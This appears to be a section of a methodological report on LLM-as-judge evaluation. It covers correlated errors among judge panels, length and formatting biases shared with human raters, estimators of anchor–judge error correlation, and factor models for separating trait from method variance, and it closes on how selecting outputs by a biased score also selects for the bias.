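In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common of these labels as correct.

The nine judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent.

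Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure for the full set from 2.2 to 1.9.

The newest evidence covers stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses to 400 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark with reference labels:

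| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number measures the judges' independence, not their accuracy. Ten judges that flipped coins would have an effective number of ten. The small models score well partly because many of their errors are haphazard, but three frontier judges with an effective number of 1.4 were right far more often. Mixing strong and weak judges gave the best majority-vote accuracy on a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF (71.3%, against 68.0% for the three frontier judges), but not on RewardBench.

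The same point weakens Kohli's comparison of the LLM panel with people. He estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, about twice the figure for the panel. Part of that advantage could come from people making more random errors, which are uncorrelated across raters.

Mistakes in the reference labels may explain some of the high correlation between frontier judges' errors. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly counts as making the same error. Suppose three judges err independently on 3% of pairs and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors correlate at 0.59, close to the 0.56 in the table. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for the ten open-weight judges, which make so many real errors that wrong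 labels have little effect. Someone would have to recheck the pairs on which all three frontier judges disagreed with the label to find out how much of the 0.56 comes from the judges' own errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch raise the same problem about their own results. Their judges included Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges repeated its error 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of material with graded scales. They note that noisy labels or severity shared by the judges could produce this second pattern.

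The agreement figures suggest that noise in the human labels explains much of the gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with the labels. On four of the six sets with several human raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a single rater agreed with the other raters. The clear exception was essays by language learners, where the judges' agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels, while a single rater's agreement with the others was 0.50. Label noise can't explain the gap there, but the judges' severity might, since they gave lower scores than the raters did and this measure of agreement penalises a constant difference.

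### Why more families and better voting help only a little

Using judges from several model families reduces errors such as each judge's preference for its own family, but much of the error remains. In Kohli's study, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two judges from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 across frontier providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. A panel with only one kind of model can still be much worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of only Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries.

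Weighting the votes does not help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *CARE* (2026) models hidden influences that several judges share, some of which turn out to be associated with length or style. It reports more accurate combined scores than averaging or majority voting. This can work when judges differ in how strongly a bias affects them. If all of them had the same bias to the same degree, nothing in their scores would distinguish it from quality.

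Shared errors also make small differences between systems look statistically significant. When ten judges compare 100 pairs of responses, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent observations overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench. In 28% of these sets, the difference was significant when each vote counted as an observation but not when each pair did. An evaluator should therefore average the votes on each pair and use the number of pairs as the sample size.

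### Self-reports that agree with the judges

None of these studies shows whether judges share a bias in scoring a named quality, as opposed to making the same mistakes about which answer is right. Contreras comes closer by comparing 25 models' questionnaire answers about themselves (self-reports) with ratings of their behaviour. In that study, 151 people rated 300 of the models' 2,500 responses to ordinary user prompts. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated responses from its own provider's models.

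One of the five qualities was responsiveness, roughly the extent to which a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Across the 25 models, the correlations were:

- self-reports and judges: 0.53
- self-reports and people: 0.18
- people and judges: 0.59

People and judges agree fairly well here, so it is odd that the self-reports follow the judges so much more closely. The question is whether responsiveness alone could produce all three correlations. Suppose it could, and that the self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings have loadings of s, h and j on it. With nothing else in common, the correlations would be

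- self-reports and judges: s × j
- self-reports and people: s × h
- people and judges: h × j

Multiplying the first by the third gives s × h × j². Since j² is a share of the judges' variance, it can't exceed 1. So if the loadings are not negative, the correlation between self-reports and people must be at least as large as the product of the other two, which is 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31 (Contreras gives 0.32). The observed correlation is 0.18. Responsiveness would have to explain about 170% of the variance in the judges' ratings to fit these numbers.

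Random error can't explain the violation, because it only lowers a measure's loading, which this calculation already allows for. The violation therefore suggests that self-reports and judges share something that people's ratings lack. The reliability of people's ratings, 0.47, gives one possible estimate of its size. If those ratings contained only responsiveness and random error, h would be √0.47, or 0.69. The loadings would then be 0.86 for the judges and 0.26 for the self-reports, which would explain 0.23 of the 0.53 correlation between them. The remaining 0.30 would be shared method variance.

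These results come from only 25 models, however. The observed correlation falls short of the bound by 0.14, but the 95% interval runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to an excess of 0.07, so a single common factor remains possible. A direct test of whether self-reports correlated more strongly with judges than with people gave a p-value of 0.04, uncorrected for the number of qualities tested. Such a shortfall can also arise easily. Deference, another of the five qualities, misses the bound by about 0.14 too, though none of its correlations (0.14, −0.10 and 0.25, in the same order) is clearly different from zero. Contreras calls the finding on responsiveness suggestive, and the data support no stronger claim.

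The design shows that a panel can miss a bias its judges share. If all three judges reward the same general "helpful assistant" manner that models also claim to have, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the bias, and neither does preventing them from rating their own providers' models.

### Word count and verbosity

The verbosity ratings from the same study are a more concrete case because they can be compared with word counts. The questionnaire defined verbosity through disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, so a long answer need not be verbose if the question called for it. Yet the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44, so length accounts for 76% of the variance in the judges' ratings and 19% in people's. At face value, the judges mostly scored length while people scored something broader, which is a method effect on the verbosity ratings.

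Much of the difference could be noise. People's verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so their correlation with length could not exceed √0.31, or 0.56, even if they depended on length alone. Correcting for this raises their correlation with word count from 0.44 to 0.79, which means length accounts for 62% of the reliable variance. The judges still appear to rely more on length than people do, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures, and the interval on the human correlation runs from 0.08 to 0.73. Collecting more ratings per model would resolve this more efficiently than adding judges.

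### Estimating the error that people and judges share

Human ratings often serve as an anchor, meaning an outside reference against which an evaluator measures a panel's error. The usual assumption is that the anchor's own errors have nothing to do with the judges' shared error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, replaces this assumption with an estimate. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, for example ratings from two separately recruited groups of people, and it assumes that

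judge's score = quality + shared error + own error

anchor's score = quality + w × shared error + own error

where w is the amount of the judges' shared error that enters the anchor. An anchor with w = 0 is clean. Quality and shared error are unrelated, every judge responds equally to both, and the remaining errors are unrelated to everything else.

Let Q be the variance of quality and C the variance of the shared error. The covariances between the scores are then:

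| Pair | Covariance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (K) | Q + C | 0.70 |
| Judges and anchor 1 (M₁) | Q + w₁C | 0.55 |
| Judges and anchor 2 (M₂) | Q + w₂C | 0.46 |
| Two anchors (P) | Q + w₁w₂C | 0.43 |

Subtracting Q from each line leaves only the shared error, and (K − Q)(P − Q) equals (M₁ − Q)(M₂ − Q), since both are w₁w₂C². Solving for Q gives

Q = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

In the example, this gives (0.301 − 0.253) / 0.12 = 0.40 for the variance of quality, so C is 0.30, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 0.2. An evaluator who assumed that the first anchor was free of the judges' shared error would have estimated the variance of quality at 0.55 and the shared error at 0.15, half its true size.

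The formula is undefined if either anchor contains the shared error in full (w = 1), because the denominator is then zero. When w is close to 1, the estimates are very unstable. Ordinary rating scales cause a more basic problem. Sunkavalli shows that if judges and anchors all use a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, the data aren't enough to determine how contaminated an anchor is, however many anchors there are. Judges can use such a scale if at least three anchors have continuous scores.

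Judges from the same family may share an additional error that doesn't enter the anchors. If uncorrected, this family error increases K and usually makes the anchors' errors seem less correlated with the judges' shared error than they are. Calculating K only from pairs of judges from different families fixes this, because the covariance of those pairs contains no family error. The difference between the covariances within and across families then estimates the size of the family error. In simulations with six judges from three families, the true correlation between an anchor's error and the judges' shared error was 0.70. The estimated correlation was 0.65 when K included pairs from the same family and 0.70 when it excluded them.

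The remaining unsolved case is an error that affects the entire panel but not the anchors, which could come from a prompt template that all the judges use. If this error added 0.10 to every covariance between judges in the example, K would be 0.80, and the formula would give w₁ as 0.35 instead of 0.5. Comparing families can't reveal the error, because it is the same within and across them. Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on panels with a common prompting protocol, which rules out most panels in practice. The small difference between same-family and cross-family correlations in the studies by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues also suggests that separating families would often remove little of the shared error.

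So far no real panel has met the method's assumptions. One check is whether all pairs of judges have about the same covariance. A panel of three people scoring 431 stories failed it, as did a panel of six LLM judges from six providers. Sunkavalli still applied the estimator to the LLM panel, using artificial anchors whose errors were built to correlate with the judges' shared error at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, although a correlation can't exceed 1. They moved closer to the true values, at 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, only after he rescaled each judge using the known correct answers, which an evaluator would not normally have.

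### When people like length and polish too

The estimator also counts a bias as quality if it affects judges and anchors equally. This matters for human ratings because people may reward some of the same surface features as LLM judges. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue systems, reports that the bias towards longer responses is 12.9% for people and 17.3% for LLM judges. If those figures are comparable, people's bias is about three quarters as large as the judges'. In *PRIMEAPE*, people's preference for longer responses was strongest in Hindi, where it reached 85.6% on relevance. Neither result separates the effect of length from the effect of content.

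Comparisons that people consider ties show more clearly what only the judges reward. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. So human ratings can help reveal part of the judges' preference for longer responses, even if people share another part of it.

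Human judgments may be a less biased reference for formatting. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of bias mitigation with the same title as the paper on relevance judgments, compared responses with and without markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. People chose the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. But the study had only two annotators and 30 pairs, too few to tell 57% from no preference.

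When judges all favor longer outputs, a bigger panel also looks more valid. Suppose that people's ratings have a loading of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on length. One judge with loadings of 0.6 on each would correlate with those ratings at 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60. The average of very many such judges would have loadings of 0.71 on each and correlate with people's ratings at 0.71. The correlation is higher, but 30% of it still comes from length.

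Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is for. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if the goal is alignment with people, evaluators should correct judges relative to human preferences rather than in absolute terms. That is reasonable for a score meant to predict which answer users will like, but not for one meant to measure accuracy, because the long bread answer is wrong about salt even if many people enjoy reading it.

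Human ratings can be a usable anchor even if they are imprecise, since adding raters can reduce random error. But their systematic errors have to differ from the judges'. To test this for a suspected length bias, for example, an evaluator can have one group of people rate the original answers and another rate the same answers with padding that adds no information. If the padding raises both the people's and the judges' accuracy scores, their agreement can't show that either is right about accuracy. A better anchor for accuracy would be the share of claims in each answer that are correct, found by fact-checking every claim.

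## Can a statistical model separate trait variance from method variance?

Campbell and Fiske's criteria can reveal method variance, but they don't estimate how much of a score it accounts for. Confirmatory factor analysis is meant to do that. A researcher specifies which hidden variables, or factors, affect each score, and a program searches for the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed correlations. The score model already has this form, because each score is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. But several combinations of trait and method loadings can reproduce the same correlations.

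### Three ways to model the method

The correlated trait-correlated method model has one factor for each trait and one for each method. Every score loads on the factor for its own trait and the factor for its own method, and each score has its own pair of loadings, a and b. The predicted correlations are those of the score model, where φ links two traits and ρ links two methods' biases:

- same trait, different methods: a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ρ
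- different traits, same method: a₁a₂φ + b₁b₂
- different traits, different methods: a₁a₂φ + b₁b₂ρ

The model assumes that trait and method effects add together, that traits don't correlate with methods, and that random errors are unrelated. It also gives each method a single bias factor. A judge that rewarded length when scoring accuracy, and formal wording when scoring clarity, would have two biases that one factor could not represent properly.

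The correlated uniqueness model has no method factors. Whatever the trait factor doesn't explain in a score goes into a remainder, called the uniqueness. Remainders may correlate freely within a method, so a judge can have several biases, but remainders from different methods must be unrelated. The predictions become:

- same trait, different methods: a₁a₂
- different traits, same method: a₁a₂φ + θ
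- different traits, different methods: a₁a₂φ

Here θ is the covariance between the two remainders.

The psychologist Michael Eid proposed a third model, known as correlated trait-correlated method minus one. One method serves as the reference and has no method factor:

reference score = a × T + e

other score = a × T + b × M + e

In this model, T is the trait as the reference method measures it. M is the part of another method's scores that the reference scores can't predict.

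Three traits and three methods give nine scores, which have nine variances and 36 covariances. The program therefore has 45 known quantities from which to estimate the following parameters:

| | Correlated methods | Correlated uniqueness | One method fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait loadings | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Method loadings | 9 | – | 6 |
| Correlations between traits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Correlations between methods | 3 | – | 1 |
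| Error or remainder variances | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Covariances between remainders | – | 9 | – |
| Total | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Known quantities left over | 12 | 15 | 17 |

### Why a positive count does not secure a solution

A model with more unknowns than known quantities can't have a unique solution. None of the three models has more than 45 unknowns, but that doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because several of the 45 known quantities may carry the same information.

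The earlier worked example with people, a judge and a metric shows the problem. The first column below lists the values used to construct that matrix. The values in the second column reproduce all 36 correlations just as exactly.

| | Original values | Alternative values |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two traits | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| People: trait and method loadings | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.53 |
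| Judge: trait and method loadings | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.77 |
| Metric: trait and method loadings | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.42, 0.48 |
| Biases of people and judge | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Biases of people and metric | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Biases of judge and metric | 0.00 | 0.24 |

For instance, the second column gives 0.67 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.77 × 0.35 for people's and the judge's accuracy scores, which is 0.48, as before.

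The alternative values come from moving the variance that the three traits share from the trait factors to the method factors. Each trait loading is multiplied by √0.70, and the variance removed becomes a bias that all three methods share. Moving only part of this variance works equally well, so there are infinitely many solutions. In one solution the traits are related and the methods share no bias, while in the other the traits are unrelated and all three methods share a bias. Collecting more outputs would not show which is correct, because both solutions predict the same correlations.

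This exchange works because each method has the same loadings for all three traits. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but Kenny points out that the model breaks down when the loadings on each factor are equal or when the factors lack discriminant validity, and that actual data usually come close to one of these cases. The answer then depends on small differences between correlations, which random error can easily distort. Very unequal loadings also cause trouble, since loadings near zero create identification problems too, and large ones can lead to negative estimates of error variance.

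If the researcher assumes that people's bias and the judge's are uncorrelated, only the first column still fits. But this assumption doesn't follow from the scores, and there is some evidence that people and the judge share a bias toward longer answers.

Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, tested identification by constructing correlation matrices from known loadings, with no sampling error, and checking whether a program could recover those loadings. In one equal-loading case, the program failed with all ten sets of values they tried and gave warnings of a possible identification problem in nine. In a test with only two methods, they fixed one loading at its true value. The program then converged without warnings and reported a perfect fit, but its estimates were mostly far from the values used to construct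 the matrix. Wrong estimates can fit well because fit measures how closely the estimates reproduce the correlations.

### How often the models work

Model fitting can also fail in more visible ways. The program may not converge on a solution, or it may converge on one with impossible values, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. Researchers call a solution proper if the program converged and the solution has no impossible values.

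Marsh and Bailey compared the first two models on 255 matrices from a survey of American high-school boys and on 180 simulated matrices. The survey's four waves of questions served as the methods.

| | Survey matrices | Simulated matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated trait-correlated method | 24% proper | 22% proper |
| Correlated uniqueness | 99% proper | 96% proper |

The first model did better with more variables and larger samples. It gave proper solutions for all three of the largest matrices, which had seven traits, four methods and 1,556 respondents. With three traits and three methods, it usually failed to do so even on data simulated from the model itself, including samples of 1,000. The model is therefore a poor choice for the small matrices that evaluators of AI output are most likely to have, although these failures don't show that it describes the data wrongly.

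Brannick and Spector had similar results when they fitted the first model to 18 published matrices. The program failed to converge for 12 of them, and 17 had inadmissible estimates. Chance variation in small samples probably doesn't explain these failures, because only two of the eight matrices with samples above 200 converged, and one of those two solutions was inadmissible.

Later researchers tried to fix the model. Lance and Fan (2015), in *Convergence, Admissibility, and Fit of Alternative Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models*, compared six models on 258 samples of previously reported data. One was a version of the original model that estimates the square root of each error variance, so the variance can't be negative. Fan and Lance (2016), in *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data*, reported from simulations that this change raises the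 rates of convergence and admissible solutions.

A higher rate of proper solutions is useful only if those solutions are right. Marsh (1989), in *Many Problems and a Few Solutions*, found that such reformulations tended to hide the symptoms of a badly defined solution without removing the cause. An estimate that would have been negative may end up at zero. Both solutions for the worked example are proper, so we can't decide between them by ruling out impossible values.

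Kenny's example of managers' performance shows why fit is also a poor guide. Supervisors, subordinates and the managers themselves rated the managers on administration, feedback and consideration. Chi-square, which measures misfit, should be near the degrees of freedom, the number of known quantities left over after estimating the model. It was 9.19 with 12 degrees of freedom for the first model and 18.73 with 15 for the correlated uniqueness model, so both fitted acceptably.

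With three traits, the correlated uniqueness model is normally equivalent to the first model with all correlations between methods set to zero. The difference in chi-square therefore tests those three correlations, and it favours including them (p = 0.02). Yet the better-fitting solution had several weak trait loadings and one negative loading, which would mean that a rater gave lower scores to managers who were better on that trait. The correlated uniqueness solution was easier to interpret, with trait loadings ranging from 0.24 for subordinates' ratings of feedback to 0.76 for supervisors' ratings of administration. The average absolute covariance among the remainders was 0.25 for subordinates' ratings and 0.09 for the managers' self-ratings, which suggests more method variance in the subordinates' ratings.

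### The cost of assuming unrelated methods

The correlated uniqueness model usually gives an answer because it assumes that the methods' biases are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). If the methods do share a bias, the model counts the shared part as trait variance. *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data* (Conway, Lievens and colleagues, 2004) shows that the correlation between two methods' scores of the same trait is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ρ, but the model attributes all of it to the trait term, a₁a₂.

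Marsh and Bailey found only trivial bias from correlations between methods. On average, the model overestimated trait loadings by 0.02 and trait correlations by 0.047. Conway and colleagues pointed out that the size of this bias depends on the product of two method loadings and the correlation between the methods. A high correlation adds little bias if the loadings are low, as they were in earlier simulations.

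To choose realistic values, they reviewed 147 published matrices, in which the median method loading was 0.48 and the median correlation between methods was 0.31. They then simulated 3,600 matrices with trait loadings averaging 0.60 and trait correlations averaging 0.50. The table applies their equations to the average values in three of their conditions. For simplicity, it treats all loadings of the same kind as equal.

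| Method loading | Correlation between methods | Estimated trait loading (true value 0.60) | Estimated trait correlation (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

In the last row, the trait appears to explain 57% of the variance in each score when it explains only 36%. This makes the scores look more valid, and the traits less distinct, than they are. The simulations confirmed that the bias is substantial when method loadings and method correlations are both high.

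LLM judges probably belong near the bottom of this table. Errors correlated at 0.39 on average among Kohli's nine judges, and at 0.56 among three frontier judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues. These figures make unrelated biases implausible, although correlations between single errors are not the same as correlations between method factors. An evaluator who used three LLM judges as the three methods would mistake much of their shared bias for trait variance.

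Poor fit can sometimes reveal the problem. In one of Conway and colleagues' conditions, with three traits, high method loadings and 125 cases, 83% of the solutions fitted well when the methods correlated at 0.10, but only 1% did when they correlated at 0.50. The loadings in those simulations differed from score to score. If the loadings were equal, as in the table, the biased estimates would reproduce the correlations perfectly, so the fit would not reveal the bias.

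An evaluator who expects two judges to share a bias can let their remainders correlate while keeping people's remainders separate. Marsh and Bailey consider such additions weak if the researcher selects them by looking at the same data. Choosing the correlation before seeing the data avoids that objection, but the model still assumes that people's biases are unrelated to the judges' biases.

### What a method factor may contain

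Even if the program returns a proper solution with a strong judge factor, calling that factor bias is an interpretation. Marsh quotes the statistician Karl Jöreskog, who described method factors as "what is left over after all trait factors have been eliminated". What is left over can include anything that affects one method's scores on several traits.

The organisational psychologist Charles Lance and his colleagues object that a rater factor may contain real information about the trait. A manager's subordinates see behaviour that the manager's supervisor never sees, so their ratings can differ from the supervisor's and still be correct. The same could happen with an LLM judge. If it detects that an answer relies on an outdated law, it may lower its scores for accuracy, completeness and usefulness together. If neither the panel nor the metric detects the problem, the statistical model will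 attribute those correct reductions to the judge factor.

Outside evidence can help show whether a model has separated trait variance from method variance, which the scores alone can't do. Marsh added external measures of validity to the factor models and correlated these measures with the trait factors and the supposed method factors. In all three of his studies, the method factors in at least some models appeared to contain trait variance, either alongside method variance or instead of it. The correlated uniqueness model seemed less prone to this problem.

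For accuracy, the external measure could be the share of claims that fact-checkers find correct, as long as they don't see any of the scores. If the judge factor predicts this share after the evaluator controls for the accuracy factor, the judge's scores contain information about accuracy that the other methods missed. If it doesn't, and the judge's scores rise when someone pads an answer with empty sentences, bias is the better explanation. The judge factor could also predict the share even though padding raises the scores, since a knowledgeable judge can still favor long answers.

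### What it means to make people the reference

Eid's model defines the trait through one method, which the evaluator chooses as the reference, so there is no need to work out what all the methods have in common. It suits methods that are structurally different. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* uses it for ratings of children's behaviour by mothers, fathers and teachers, who each see only part of what a child does. Geiser and colleagues suspected that some common failures, such as method factors with no significant loadings, arise when a study's model doesn't match the kind of methods it uses.

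The model treats the methods unequally, so its results depend on which method is the reference. For the worked example, the table below shows the share of each method's reliable variance that the reference can predict. The last column shows the share that comes from the trait.

| Method | Predictable from people | Predictable from the judge | Due to the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 37% | 88% |
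| Judge | 37% | – | 42% |
| Metric | 53% | 26% | 61% |

The metric looks better than the judge when people are the reference, but it looks poor when the judge is the reference, because the judge's own bias becomes part of the trait and the metric doesn't share it. The other 74% of the metric's reliable variance would then be counted as method variance. To calculate these shares from real data, an evaluator needs several indicators of each score, so that the model can separate random error from variance specific to a method.

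If people are chosen as the reference method, "accuracy" means accuracy as people rate it, including their mistakes and preferences. This matters most when people and the judge share a bias. In an earlier example, the panel had loadings of 0.60 on accuracy and 0.50 on length, while the judge had loadings of 0.50 and 0.60. The panel's scores would predict 97% of the judge's reliable variance, although accuracy accounts for only 41% of it. The model would show almost no method variance in the judge's scores.

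Human ratings are therefore a sensible reference for predicting how people will rate new answers, but fact-checks are a better one for measuring accuracy. The evaluator can't use the model to find errors in the chosen reference.

### A matrix corrected for random error

Marsh and colleagues instead apply Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to correlations between factors. Each combination of trait and method gets its own factor, measured by several questions. For example, the factor for accuracy as scored by an LLM judge could use three questions, about false claims, misleading omissions and wrong figures. The model does not divide each factor into a trait part and a method part, so it avoids the first model's identification problem and, according to Marsh and colleagues, rarely fails to converge.

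The program then tests the criteria by averaging the validity coefficients, subtracting the average of the correlations they should exceed, and computing a standard error for the difference. This replaces a count of passes and failures with an estimate of how clearly the scores meet each criterion.

Marsh and colleagues showed this with data on 18,047 students from four countries. They measured five traits (four motivational, plus achievement) in each of five school subjects, which took the place of methods. This produced 25 factors and 300 correlations between them. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the average correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average between different traits in the same subject.

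The second difference is statistically clear because its standard error is only about 0.005. With 300 outputs instead of 18,047 students, the standard error would be about eight times as large, and a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The individual correlations also varied widely around the averages. Achievement in one subject correlated with achievement in another at 0.68 to 0.82, while mathematical and biological self-concept correlated at only 0.13. Two of the five traits, achievement and aspirations, had only one indicator in each subject, which limited the correction for error.

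Correcting for random error can change whether a method passes a criterion. In the worked example, the metric's accuracy scores correlated at 0.30 with the judge's accuracy scores and at 0.24 with the metric's own clarity scores, so the metric passed the test of discrimination within a method. After correction, the correlations are 0.51 and 0.57, and the metric fails. The metric is very noisy, and both sets of scores in the second correlation come from it, so noise had lowered that correlation more and made the metric look better at separating traits than it was.

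The correction removes only error that differs between a factor's indicators, so several differently worded questions are better than repeated runs of the same question. Like the usual correction for random error, it doesn't remove bias that the indicators share.

Average scores matter too, because correlations don't show whether one method scores more severely than another. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, recommend including averages in the model after testing whether the questions work the same way for every method. If the judge treats a question about omissions as one about length and people don't, a difference between their average scores doesn't only reflect severity.

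### Variance components for large sets of judge scores

LLM judges can produce far more scores than most human panels. An evaluator might have five judges score 400 answers on four traits in three runs, which gives 24,000 scores. Generalizability theory is designed for crossed data like these. It divides the variance among sources such as answers, judges, traits, runs and their combinations.

Marsh and colleagues show that the main components can also be calculated from a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The table lists these components for the worked example, along with their results for the students, where school subjects take the place of methods.

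| Component | Calculation from average correlations | Worked example | Student data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General level | different traits, different methods | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Specific to a trait | same trait across methods, minus the general level | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Specific to a method | different traits within a method, minus the general level | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Remainder | everything else | 0.35 | 0.33 |

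For AI outputs, the trait-specific component measures how far the methods agree that an answer is, say, more accurate than it is clear. The method-specific component includes halo. If the evaluator analyses raw scores rather than correlations, there is also a component for severity, which made up 16.7% of the variance in the essay audit. The evaluator can use these components to calculate whether another judge, another run or more questions would improve the scores most.

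The general component can reflect bias shared between methods as well as general quality. If the judge's bias and the metric's bias correlate at 0.5, the general component rises from 0.12 to 0.16 and the method-specific component falls from 0.25 to 0.21, because part of the shared bias now looks like general quality. The trait-specific component, like the gap in the original matrix, changes only if the shared bias differs between traits, so it is the safer figure to report.

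Components are also averages across methods, so they don't show which method contributes most of the method-specific variance. In the worked example, that method is the judge, which a reader can see in the matrix but not in the component.

The remainder is harder to interpret. In the worked example it is nearly all random error. Marsh and colleagues had removed most random error from the student data, so they treat their remainder of 0.33 as variance specific to particular combinations of trait and subject. They also report that the strength of the associations varied between combinations, and argue that standard additive factor models can't detect this. The size of the remainder alone doesn't prove them right, because an additive model can include variance specific to one score. Their criticism is strongest when each combination has only one score, because specific variance can't then be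 separated from random error.

Zhu's 2026 warning about classical test theory matters most when an evaluator has only one judge. Classical test theory splits a score into a true score and random error, so any mistake the judge repeats counts as true score. In the worked example, averaging ten runs of the judge would raise its reliability from 0.85 to 0.98, but the trait would still account for only 42% of the variance. Generalizability theory has the same weakness if the design varies only the runs.

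### Rasch and item response models

Many-facet Rasch models are useful when the set of scores has gaps. Suppose one judge scores answers 1 to 300 and another scores answers 201 to 500. The 100 answers they share show which judge is stricter, and the model can then place all 500 answers on one scale. A correlation between the two judges could use only the shared answers.

The model expresses severity on the log-odds scale. If an answer's quality exceeds the difficulty of a scoring step by 1 unit, a judge of average severity has odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, of giving the higher of the two adjacent scores. For a judge who is 1 unit more severe, the chance is 50%. The model can therefore correct for a harsh judge, even one who received weak answers.

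In its usual form, the model assigns each output a single quality value and assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to it. It has no method factor, so a bonus that every judge gives to long answers counts as quality.

Item response models can relax the assumption that all judges are equally sharp by giving each judge its own discrimination parameter, which plays the same role as a factor loading. Noisy judges then count for less. But a judge can also get a low discrimination because it lacks a bias that the others share.

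In the bread example, the judge and the metric both rewarded length and correlated at 0.72, while the unbiased panel correlated at 0.45 with each of them. A model with one quality factor fits these three correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.85 for the judge, 0.85 for the metric and 0.53 for the panel. In an item response model, a similar pattern would give the most weight to the two biased methods and the least to the panel, even though the panel is the best measure of accuracy.

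An item response model with separate dimensions for traits and methods would account for the length bonus. But it would then be a version of the correlated trait-correlated method model for ordered scores, such as 1 to 5, and would have the same identification problem. Determining which dimension measures accuracy would still require outside evidence, such as fact-checks and padded answers.

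## What should be checked before a score becomes a target for training or selection?

A score can be a poor target even before anyone optimises it, because it already includes any method variance. A developer who picks answers by their scores also selects for whatever else raises those scores. Under Goodhart's law, a measure also stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### What choosing the best of 16 answers selects for

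In the worked example, the judge's accuracy scores have a trait loading of 0.6 and a method loading of 0.7. Suppose a system writes 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest accuracy score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Accuracy and the judge's bias each rise by their loading times this amount:

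- accuracy: 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations
- the judge's bias: 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24 standard deviations

The chosen answer is more accurate than a typical one, but it differs even more in how formal its wording is, which the judge rewards. Choosing by a perfect measure of accuracy would have raised accuracy by 1.77.

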